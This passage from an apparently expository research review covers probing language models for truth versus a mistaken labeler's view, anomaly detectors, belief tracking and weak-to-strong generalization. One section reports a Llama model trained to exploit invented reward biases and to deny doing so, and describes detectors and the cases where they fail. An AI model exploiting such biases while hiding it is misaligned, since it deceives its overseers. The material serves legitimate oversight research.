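Later work shows that a probe can score almost perfectly without finding truth. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five pairs, a linear probe could tell the versions apart perfectly within the first three layers.

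Zolfaghari calls the trained behavior "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that the second version still holds the correct answers. The probe distinguishes two differently trained models, whereas a truth probe has to distinguish true statements from false ones within a single model. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward, because LoRA training leaves detectable traces whatever the data contain.

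The fingerprint overlapped little with the honesty direction, averaging below 0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical. But removing the fingerprint increased the honesty probe's loss by 4% to 23%, so the fingerprint may have contributed. The honesty direction also depended on wording. When Zolfaghari rephrased the questions, its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance.

Steering the models along this direction gave inconclusive results. The share of incorrect answers didn't rise or fall consistently with the strength of the steering, and each condition had only 60 questions. At the strengths tested, the models often produced strings of repeated words, and the automatic scoring was unreliable on those outputs.

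The fingerprint problem doesn't directly apply to the quirky models, because Alice's and Bob's answers come from the same weights with the same LoRA correction, and the probe compares true and false statements within that one model. The problem would apply if a researcher compared a quirky model with a separately trained honest one.

Dependence on wording is harder to dismiss. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on true and false statements after adding typos, translating the statements or reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They retrained the probes on the altered text, so a mismatch between old probes and new text couldn't by itself explain a drop in accuracy.

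They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, which rises as the model finds the text harder to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For every model and kind of probe, true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose. On simple statements, for example, the AUROC of probes on Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and then fell. The decline also occurred on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

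Haller and colleagues conclude that what models represent as truth depends on superficial resemblance to their training text. Part of the probes' decline could occur simply because a model doesn't understand a badly misspelled or awkwardly translated sentence. Llama's answers when asked directly whether a statement was true deteriorated faster than the probes did, so its activations remained somewhat more reliable.

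A high score on one fixed template may therefore overstate how well the truth survives in the quirky models. The labeled probes still worked when Mallen and colleagues varied the wording, but they had been trained on the same mixture of templates. A harder test would train a probe on some wordings and test it on others while the model answers as Bob.

### Probes that read hazards without correcting them

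If a model encodes the right answer but doesn't use it, strengthening the relevant activations might correct its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers identified 65 of the hazards (45%), but a linear probe distinguished hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

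The best intervention pushed the activations toward their average on recognized hazards. It corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of the 65 that the model had caught. Another intervention raised 20 features associated with hazards and changed no answers. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowledge and action.

The model may have had less unused knowledge than the probe's score suggests. A probe at the start of the network, before the model has done much processing, already reached 0.96, which suggests that the words themselves contain clues. One likely clue is the source of the message, since physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A probe that detected only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

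The model's answers were also better than the 45% suggests. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as recognized only if the answer contained certain phrases, so an answer that said "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead of "call your doctor" could be missed. With a broader list of phrases, the share of recognized hazards rose to 73%. This share isn't directly comparable to the probe's AUROC, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the share depends on the model's threshold for reporting a hazard. The study shows that a near-perfect probe doesn't guarantee a way to fix the model's errors, but it is weak evidence that the model had worked out the answers it failed to give.

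A probe that only flags likely mistakes can still be useful. Sun and colleagues combined their arithmetic probes into an error detector, ran it on longer problems, and asked the model to redo the steps the detector flagged. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong. The intervention worked through the prompt, so it could work even if the model didn't use the direction the probe had found.

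### A second persona that reports what the first did

Probes and interventions require researchers to find a suitable direction in the activations. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model to report on itself. They added a LoRA correction that stays off while the model answers a user. They then switch it on, and a second persona reviews the completed answer and flags any misconduct.

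They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases, such as a supposed preference for answers that mention a country's population, and to deny doing so. The model never admitted to this behavior without the extra training. After that training, the second persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which had never learned about the biases, flagged 46.1% of the same bias-exploiting answers.

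The examples used to train the second persona contained none of these biases, yet its reviews often named the bias involved. When asked about itself in an empty conversation, it could sometimes list several. The model could therefore use information it had learned to deny, once a small amount of training led it to report that information. This goes further than a probe result, which shows only that an outside classifier can read the information.

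The second persona may not be reading what the first was computing as it wrote the answer. In the most accurate versions, the correction was active while the model reprocessed the whole conversation, so the activations it used differed from the originals. When Dietz and colleagues left the original activations unaltered and switched on the correction only for the review, overall accuracy fell from 96% to 85–87%. The lists of biases that the model produced in empty conversations must come from its weights, because there was no earlier answer to inspect.

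The method also faces the human simulator problem. A separate AI model wrote the reviews used for training, so the second persona could learn to predict that reviewer's output instead of reporting what the model knows. Dietz and colleagues tried to discourage this by giving the reviewer information that an outside observer wouldn't have. The reviewer saw answers to two versions of each task, one with instructions designed to cause misconduct and one without.

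To estimate how much the second persona relied on surface clues, they paired answers with the wrong instructions. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model trained and tested on its own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on Qwen's answers, which it could judge only from the text. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. The estimate is rough because the two models' answers may differ in other ways, but it suggests that about half of the effect came from clues that any reader of the text could have used.

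Dietz and colleagues also compared the method with linear probes on Qwen3-14B. The second persona was 93.9% accurate and the probe 88.2% on kinds of misconduct included in training, compared with 90.6% and 81.0% on kinds left out. The second persona did badly at detecting invented statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can make up a figure without representing it as false, in which case there would be no hidden truth for either method to detect.

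## What the model represents about the mistaken labeler

A model that imitates a mistaken labeler must compute the labeler's mistakes somehow, whether or not it also still represents the truth. Researchers looking for "the labeler's view" as a separate pattern in the activations have to define that phrase, because several different patterns fit it and a probe can easily confuse them.

Take the supervisor who ranks cities by winter weather. The student might hold only a signal for who it is imitating, which appears along with this supervisor's name and carries no information about cities. It might represent what the supervisor would answer, with a pattern that marks "London lies farther north than Toronto" as something this person would reject. Or it might represent what the supervisor believes and why, including that the person has compared winters and hasn't looked at a map. These representations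 should respond differently when a researcher changes the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Who is being imitated | What the labeler would answer | What the labeler believes and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeler with other habits | Changes | Changes where the two labelers disagree | Changes |
| Another pair of cities | Stays the same | Follows the labeler's rule | Follows the labeler's reasons |
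| The same labeler, now holding a map | Stays the same | Stays the same if the model has learned only the rule | Changes |

### Who is being imitated

The best evidence for a persona signal comes from mechanistic anomaly detection. Mallen and colleagues measured how far a question's probe scores were from those for Alice's easy questions. This is simpler than the version ARC had hoped for, which would be based on detailed explanations of the model's computation.

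They fitted a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to the lists of scores for Alice's easy questions. If its average is μ and its covariance matrix is Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new list *x* is

√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

Suppose there are only two probes, one in a middle layer and one in a late layer. On Alice's easy questions, both scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and their correlation is 0.9. A statement that scores 3 on both probes has a distance of about 1.0, while one that scores 3 on one probe and −3 on the other has a distance of about 4.5. Each score is ordinary by itself, but the two probes almost never disagree this much on Alice's easy questions. They might on Bob's questions, if the middle layer tracks the truth and the late layer tracks his mistaken answer.

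With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, which is higher than Bob's mistakes alone can explain. Alice and Bob agree on about 68% of the hemisphere questions in the sample described earlier, so a detector that caught every disagreement and scored the rest at random would have an AUROC of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. With LDA probes, the actual AUROC for hemisphere was 0.997, so the scores must also be unusual when Bob is right. The detector seems to pick up the persona more than the error, and it reached 0.79 even on the authors dataset, where the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes.

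Johnston and colleagues ran a retest with 16 names per persona. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A detector that merely reacted to unfamiliar names would flag both groups. On Mistral, a Mahalanobis detector that used the activations directly improved only on modular addition.

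The best method scores a whole batch of unlabeled test questions together. It first rescales the activations so that Alice's easy questions vary equally in every direction. A batch that mixes two personas varies more along the direction that separates them, and the method gives that direction extra weight. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the Mahalanobis detector, which scores one question at a time, averaged 0.816 and 0.741. On Llama, the batch method did slightly better where the personas agree (0.806) than where they disagree (0.766), which again suggests that it wasn't mainly detecting mistakes.

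Johnston and colleagues also looked for a more general signal of error. They trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements and used its score to detect the Bob-like names on Mistral. The average AUROC was 0.642. The probe did fairly well on hemisphere, at 0.842, but scored 0.408 on addition, slightly worse than guessing. Imitating Bob apparently doesn't put the model into the same recognizable state of error for every subject.

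### Why some personas are hard to detect

For Llama, at least one detector worked perfectly on each of the five arithmetic datasets, but the best detector on the population dataset reached only 0.581. Llama had learned to answer differently for the Bob-like names on that dataset, so a missing quirk can't explain the failure.

EleutherAI traced much of the variation to the distance between the two personas' average activations. The measure is

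*S* = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where the trace, Tr(Σ), adds up the variance in every dimension. Llama's personas lay closer together than Mistral's. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well at layers where *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

A model can have a persona signal even when *S* is low. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and *S* is 0.01. The squared distance between the personas' averages is then about 41, so they are 6.4 standard deviations apart along one direction. A probe trained on both personas would separate them almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis detector has no examples from Bob, so it can't pick out that direction and instead adds up the squared deviations in all 4,096 dimensions. For Alice's questions, this sum averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, and Bob's name raises the average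 by only 41. The AUROC is therefore about 0.63. If *S* rises to 0.1, the AUROC exceeds 0.99.

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, but the calculation shows how a model can switch personas without a detector detecting the change. Llama must have distinguished the two groups of names somewhere, since its answers about population depended on which group a name was in.

EleutherAI found only a weak relationship between how far apart the personas were in the activations and how far apart they were in the model's output (*R*² = 0.18), so a strong persona signal doesn't imply a large change in the answers. Other detectors estimated how much each part of the network affected the final answer, an approach closer to ARC's original idea. EleutherAI reported that these didn't consistently beat detectors that used only activations, and it later gave the work a lower priority.

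### What the labeler would answer

A model could represent Bob's name clearly without representing his answers until it needs them. To look for his answers when the model doesn't need them, Mallen and colleagues reversed their main transfer test. They trained probes on Bob's labels with Bob in the prompt, then applied them with Alice in the prompt, when the model outputs the correct answer. On disagreement examples, the probes' predictions didn't follow the model's output. Truth probes had also succeeded in Bob's prompts, and Mallen and colleagues took the two results together as evidence that the models represent what each persona knows, whichever persona is in the prompt.

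The Chameleon hypothesis holds that the model has one central answer and adjusts its output for Bob. If the central answer is the truth, a probe trained on Bob's prompts might learn to read the truth plus the adjustment. With Alice in the prompt there is no adjustment, so this probe would give the correct answer, as the model does. The actual probes behaved differently in the reversed test, which counts against this version of the hypothesis.

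But the probes may be detecting a property of the question that happens to match Bob's rule, rather than anything the model learned about Bob. His hemisphere labels depend only on a city's longitude, and his inference labels only on a word such as "not", so probes for them might work equally well on a model that had never seen his answers. Researchers could check this by fitting the same probes to the base model before fine-tuning.

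Arithmetic offers a better test, because an ordinary model has no use for checking whether a proposed sum is the correct one with its first digit raised by one. However, the equation comes before the name in these prompts, so the model could compute both Alice's and Bob's judgments before it reaches the name. Bob's judgment would then be present in Alice's prompts too. Putting the name first would show whether the model still computes Bob's judgment after reading Alice's name, when that judgment is no longer needed.

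A model's internal representations can also reflect the beliefs of a persona it knows from pretraining. In their role-playing experiments, Sturgeon and colleagues compared falsehoods a persona would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. When Llama 3.3 70B took on a persona, a truth probe's scores fell less for the falsehoods the persona would have believed than for those it would have rejected. This held for all 15 personas, whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned on answers in character. When the researchers used biographical facts instead of a named persona, facts shuffled from other personas did not reproduce the effect.

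The activations therefore contain some information about what a historical figure would accept. This information shifts the truth probe's scores, so the scores depend partly on the persona's opinions. The experiment can't show whether the model also represents those opinions in a separate pattern, because the probe learned only to distinguish true statements from false ones.

### When a probe finds an opinion instead of the truth

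A researcher looking for the truth may find a labeler's opinion by accident. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with CCS and other methods that use no labels. In its experiments, unlike those with quirky models, Alice is the character whose opinion differs from the truth.

In one experiment, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, had to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and added a remark, chosen at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. With this remark in the prompt, the methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Her opinion was the more prominent of the two in a plot of the three directions along which the activations varied most. The reviews split first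 by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by their actual sentiment.

As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the result has a simpler explanation than the model representing Alice's opinion. CCS compares a copy of the prompt that ends in "positive" with one that ends in "negative". Suppose a feature detects whether this last word matches the word in the remark about Alice. The feature is then active in exactly one of the two copies, so a probe that reads it is perfectly consistent and confident, and its CCS loss is zero. The probe also matches Alice's opinion every time, although it only compares two words.

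Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Let *h* be any yes-or-no property of a question, with the value 0 or 1. A probe that outputs *h* for one copy of the question and 1 − *h* for the other has a consistency term of (*h* + 1 − *h* − 1)² = 0. One of the two outputs is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it. But when they added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random, many CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by that word.

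Another of their experiments rules out word matching, because Alice's opinion doesn't appear in the prompt. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. The prompt showed several texts with Alice's answers, then a final text without one. Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, where Alice gave the wrong answer out of dislike for capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points, but on texts about companies, almost half of them predicted Alice's answer instead of the correct one. They performed well on the other topics. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate on companies too.

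This Alice closely resembles Bob, since both make mistakes by a rule, and Chinchilla learned her rule from a few examples without fine-tuning. But the experiment can't separate what Alice would say from how the text is likely to continue, because the examples made another answer from Alice the natural continuation. A probe that tracked the expected continuation would give the same result. A better test would keep Alice's examples but ask for someone else's answer to the final text.

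Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in better methods. Features for what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth, so a search for consistency wouldn't single out the model's own knowledge. Collin Burns, who helped develop CCS, had suggested there might be few enough truth-like features to list them all and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short.

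As a related remedy, Canavan and colleagues later combined several directions found without labels, hoping that at least one tracked the truth. On political statements, a combination of principal components avoided sorting by political leaning. The same approach failed on online comments, where the methods kept finding toxicity instead of the property specified in the prompt. Changing a sentence's tense barely affected accuracy, unlike adding the remark about who agreed with an answer. Other people's opinions seem to be among the more prominent features in a model's activations, so they are especially likely to mislead methods that look for such features.

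### What a story character believes

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs by telling them stories in which a character misses an important event. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used such stories to probe Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contained and gave the statement two labels, one for whether it was true and one for whether Noor would believe it.

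They trained two linear probes on each of the model's attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens), one to predict the truth and one to predict the character's belief. The truth probes were accurate on many heads outside the earliest layers. The belief probes did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers.

Noor believes the true statement if Noor saw the swap, and the false one otherwise. Whether Noor believes a statement therefore depends on an exclusive-or of two facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. A weighted sum of these facts could classify at most 75% of the cases correctly, so the best heads seem to carry a combination that the model had already computed. But models also carry exclusive-ors with no apparent purpose, so this doesn't establish that the model uses Noor's belief.

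To find out, Zhu and colleagues pushed the most informative heads along various directions while the model answered questions with two options. The table gives Mistral's accuracy when asked what a character believes:

| Direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Toward "the character believes this" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
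| Away from "this is true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Toward "the character believes this, but it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Without intervention, Mistral usually attributed the true state of affairs to characters who had missed the change, so it did worse than guessing. Some of its attention heads carried information about the mistaken belief, but its output followed the truth. A quirky model answering as Bob is the reverse case, because its output follows the mistaken belief even when its activations carry information about the truth.

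Pushing along the belief direction alone did nothing, perhaps because the signal for the truth was too strong. Pushing along the direction that contrasted the two perspectives almost doubled the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.74 when the character had missed the change but fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when the character had seen it. The share of stories with both versions correct barely moved, from 0.37 to 0.38. The push apparently made DeepSeek answer with false beliefs more often without helping it identify when a character held one.

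The direction found in Mistral also had some effect on other tasks. It raised accuracy from 0.30 to 0.40 on questions about what a character who had missed the change would do next. Zhu and colleagues also checked which words of a story influenced the activations along such directions. The most influential words described what the character wanted and did, the change itself, and whether the character noticed it. These facts determine the character's belief, so the direction seems to reflect more than a habit of expecting mistakes.

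Later experiments suggest that this ability is real but fragile. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up study of several model families found that representations of belief were more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models. Representations of an all-knowing observer's beliefs were fairly stable, but those of other people's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same pair of probes to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as input, and found that many attention heads represented the main character's beliefs.

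### How a model works out the belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) examined the steps Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes to answer such questions. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a different container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw the other character fill it.

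Prakash and colleagues found that the model tags each character, container and drink with its order of appearance. At the word for each drink, the model also stores the tags of its character and container. When the question names a character and a container, the model uses their tags to find the tag of the right drink, then retrieves the drink itself. The researchers call each retrieval a lookback and compare it to following a pointer to an address in computer memory. This arrangement makes sense because the model reads the story before the question.

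They tested this account by copying activations from another story into the original one. The original story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the answer was coffee. In the other story, the answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. When they copied the activations at the final token from layers after 56, the model answered "tea", so those activations held the drink itself. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so those activations must have held something like "the first drink" instead of the name of a drink.

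Another lookback handles who can see whom. If the story adds that one character can observe the other, the model tags that sentence and later uses the tag to retrieve information about the observed character. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations for this sentence from a story in which the character could observe the other into one in which the character couldn't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The copying worked at layers 10 to 23, before the model had used the tag. They couldn't determine exactly what information the model retrieves, but its answer depended on what the character had been able to see, and this kind of dependence distinguishes a belief from a fixed rule.

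The characters in these stories are either right or ignorant, never mistaken. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, the source of Zhu and colleagues' false-belief stories. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the account describes how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) argues that belief and reality share a slot for values, and that the model separates them by how it routes information. The same slot also serves nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes. A probe might still read the two perspectives separately, as it did in Mistral, because it could pick up the results of the routing. Reading them separately therefore doesn't prove that the model stores the facts in one place and each character's beliefs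 in another.

### Why a false belief is more than a rule

The stories give the model all the information it needs to predict a character's mistake. The text describes both the swap and whether Noor noticed it, so the model can work out what Noor believes the first time Noor appears. Bob's prompts contain no evidence of what he believes. Although the hemisphere prompts ask whether he "thinks" that a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere, training on the labels rewards the model for following a rule.

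Bob's answer to a question *q* is a fixed function *f*(*q*), while Noor's is *g*(*q*, *e*), where *e* is the evidence available to Noor. A model can learn *f* by connecting a name to some property of the question, but to learn *g* it has to track the evidence separately from the true state of the world.

The output alone may not show which kind of function the model has learned. ARC gives a similar example in which a story character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it lacks the right one, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it or would lie. A quirky model may also have learned to pair a certain name with a certain error.

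The belief-tracking studies show that language models have some mechanisms for computing *g* from a story, but not that fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels makes the models use them. A rule is enough to reproduce Bob's mistakes, and is probably easier to learn than a model of his evidence. A model of the supervisor's evidence would be more useful if one cause produced many different mistakes. For example, if a person judges the vault only by its cameras, a robber can fool them in dozens of ways.

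ARC has sketched a toy world that could provide such a labeler. A robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid. Two cameras detect only color, and a pressure plate detects only weight. A labeler who relies on these readings would call the diamond safe whenever objects of the right color and weight had replaced it. Researchers could fine-tune a model on this labeler's answers for some kinds of substitution and then test it on others. If it predicted the new mistakes, it would have learned more than a list of situations that fool the labeler. They could then let the labeler look directly at the grid in some prompts, to see whether the model's predictions depend on what the labeler has seen or only on the sensor readings.

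## Students trained on weak labels with no sign of who labeled

Training rewards a quirky model for distinguishing the correct answer from Bob's, because the persona cue determines which one matches the label. A student with a single supervisor gets no such cue, so it may not develop the separation that researchers found by probing quirky models.

### What the persona cue supplies

In the earlier toy model, the persona *c* determines whether a quirky model outputs the truth *t* or Bob's answer *b*. If every label comes from the mistaken supervisor, *c* is always −1 and the output is always *b*. A quirky model needs *t* to answer Alice's prompts correctly, but a student with a single supervisor needs *t* only if it has to work out *b* from it. If it doesn't, any separate record of the truth must be left over from pretraining or arise as a by-product.

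The cue also helps the researcher, who can train a probe on Alice's prompts and apply it to Bob's. With a single supervisor, the researcher has no separate context in which the model outputs the truth, only questions that the supervisor happens to get right.

### Probing a weakly supervised student

The closest test without a persona cue comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which used a small language model in place of a human supervisor. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and collected its predictions on new questions. They then fine-tuned a larger model on these predictions, called weak labels. The mistakes in the weak labels came from the small model's limited ability, not from a rule the researchers had written.

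The students almost always became more accurate than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. This gap is the difference between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy of the same student fine-tuned on correct labels. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

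To see how easily the truth could be read from the student, the team trained linear probes on its final activations. These are the average accuracies on a subset of the language tasks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels, base model | 72% |
| Probe trained on correct labels, after fine-tuning on weak labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels, no probe | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels raised the probe's accuracy from 72% on the base model to 78%, which closed 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning on correct labels (82%). The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, so the student's last layer held information about the truth that its answers didn't fully reflect.

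The average accuracy doesn't show how the probe did on the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions. A probe that is right on 78 might match the supervisor on those 70 and correct 8 of the 30 mistakes. Or it might correct all 30 mistakes but get 22 of the other questions wrong. The first probe would mostly track the supervisor's answers, while the second would track the truth with some noise.

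The probe also needed correct labels, so it shows only how much of the truth was available, as does the probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on Bob's prompts. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on the weak labels only in the base model, so they didn't test whether the fine-tuned student kept a separate record of its supervisor's answers.

### Why weak labels might bring the truth out

When weak labels are mostly correct, any feature that tracks the truth helps a student predict them. Let the truth *t* and the weak label *y* each be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the supervisor be wrong at rate *e* on both kinds of question. The correlation between *y* and *t* is then 1 − 2*e*, so labels with 25% mistakes still have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. If a base model represents the truth only faintly in its last layer, strengthening that signal helps it predict the labels. If the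 mistakes have no pattern, the model has nothing better to learn. But if the supervisor follows a rule, the rule has a correlation of 1 with the labels, so a student that can learn the rule predicts them better from it than from the truth.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that weak labels can draw out a feature in a two-layer network. They assume pretraining has narrowed the feature down to a space of *s* dimensions without identifying its exact direction. The student then learns the direction from the weak model's outputs in roughly *s*^(3/2) steps, or about 1,000 for *s* = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the weak model in the theorem already represents the direction almost exactly, and the weak model's error limits how precisely the student is guaranteed to find it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how a student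 could overcome a systematic mistake.

The supervisor's bias has an explicit role in the analysis by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Let *D* be the distance between the student's weights and the correct solution. Close enough to that solution, training pulls the student toward it with a strength of at least *μD*², while the supervisor's bias can push back by up to *φD*. The pull is sure to win only while

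*D* > *φ*/*μ*.

The student improves at first, then stalls at a distance that depends on the bias. The pull works only if pretraining has brought the student close enough.

Yao and colleagues also examined hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from the Pythia and OLMo families. Weak-to-strong training failed on early checkpoints and succeeded on later ones, and success correlated with how linearly the checkpoint represented the relevant concepts. This fits the idea that models learn to represent the truth during pretraining and weak labels elicit it. But the probes measured the models before weak training, so they don't show how the weak labels affected the representation.

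Weak labels may also damage it. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), another theoretical analysis, notes that a student trained too long on its teacher's data can forget a useful direction it learned earlier.

### What a last-layer probe can miss

Burns and colleagues tested only the final activations, which a model converts directly into its answer, so the rise from 72% to 78% may not mean that the truth became clearer throughout the network. The base model may already have represented it well in the middle layers, and fine-tuning may only have carried that representation through to the last layer. A last-layer probe can also underestimate how well a student represents the truth, since probes of the quirky models were more reliable in the middle layers.

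Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, examined each layer of models trained without a persona cue. They trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit additions and replaced 5% of the sums with random wrong numbers, without marking which ones were wrong. By step 4,000 of training, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabeled questions, although the training data never included their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to memorize the wrong answers.

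The team followed the answer through the trained model with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the activations at earlier layers. On the memorized questions, the lens gave the correct first digit about half the time at layer 2 and the wrong one about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the last, it almost always gave the wrong digit and almost never the correct one. The lens only reproduces the model's output at that layer, so a trained probe might still have found traces of the correct digit there.

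A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When the model had memorized a wrong name, a linear probe at layer 5 of 8 still found the right one more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. When Du and colleagues removed the information about who the mentor was, the model became less likely to give its memorized wrong answer, even though it could in principle have recalled that answer without identifying the mentor. The model seems to rely on the correct reasoning even when it gives a memorized wrong answer.

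So a network can keep computing the truth without any cue about the labeler, though the conditions favored this result. Because 95% of the labels were correct, the model had to learn addition, and the mistakes were random, so they followed no rule it could learn instead. If a supervisor ranks cities by winter weather, the model could learn that rule in place of the truth.

Pretrained models can also tolerate many more random mistakes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Llama-2 7B classified reviews with 95% accuracy after fine-tuning with 30% of the labels flipped, compared with 94% on clean labels. With 40% flipped, its accuracy fell to 85%, and the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B fell from 94% to 58%. When the experimenters compared each layer with the same layer of a model trained on clean labels, they found differences mainly in the layers that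 carried the most information about the task. Attention patterns changed little. These flips were random too, so the results don't show how a learnable mistake would affect the same layers.

### How much students imitate

A student can outperform its supervisor and still copy most of its mistakes. Suppose again that the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions. If the student agrees with the supervisor on 66 of those 70 and on 18 of the 30 mistakes, it is right on 66 + 12 = 78 questions and agrees with the supervisor on 84. A student that was always right would agree on only 70, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy is a sign of copying.

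Burns and colleagues found this sign in all their tasks and at all model sizes. They also found that students with much weaker supervisors often improved early in training and then got worse, all within the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) also reports significant overfitting to supervisors' wrong labels, in three series of language models on two mathematical benchmarks.

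These students learn in the same order as the rebuilt quirky models, which often learned the correct answers before Bob's exceptions. But the students' prompts don't name the labeler, so a student can't link the exceptions to a name. As it learns them, it can start making the same mistakes on every prompt of that kind.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

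They could reduce copying further by training the student partly on its own answers. The target for each question became

(1 − *α*) × weak label + *α* × student's own answer,

with the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. If the weak label is 0, the student leans toward 1 and *α* is 0.75, the target is 0.75, so training now favors the student's view. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, the student even matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it was trained on. The student must have had information of its own to disagree correctly so often, although the experiment doesn't show where it was stored.

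### Mistakes that are easy or hard to copy

The supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how much a student improves on it. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues took a model's activations on science questions and trained supervisors as linear probes on only some of the features. The student was a probe on all of them, so it could copy the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, which the student couldn't predict, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

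In a third version, they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student's accuracy was about the same as that supervisor's before the random mistakes were added, so it had filtered them out and kept the systematic ones. This agrees with the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, in which only learnable mistakes favor imitation.

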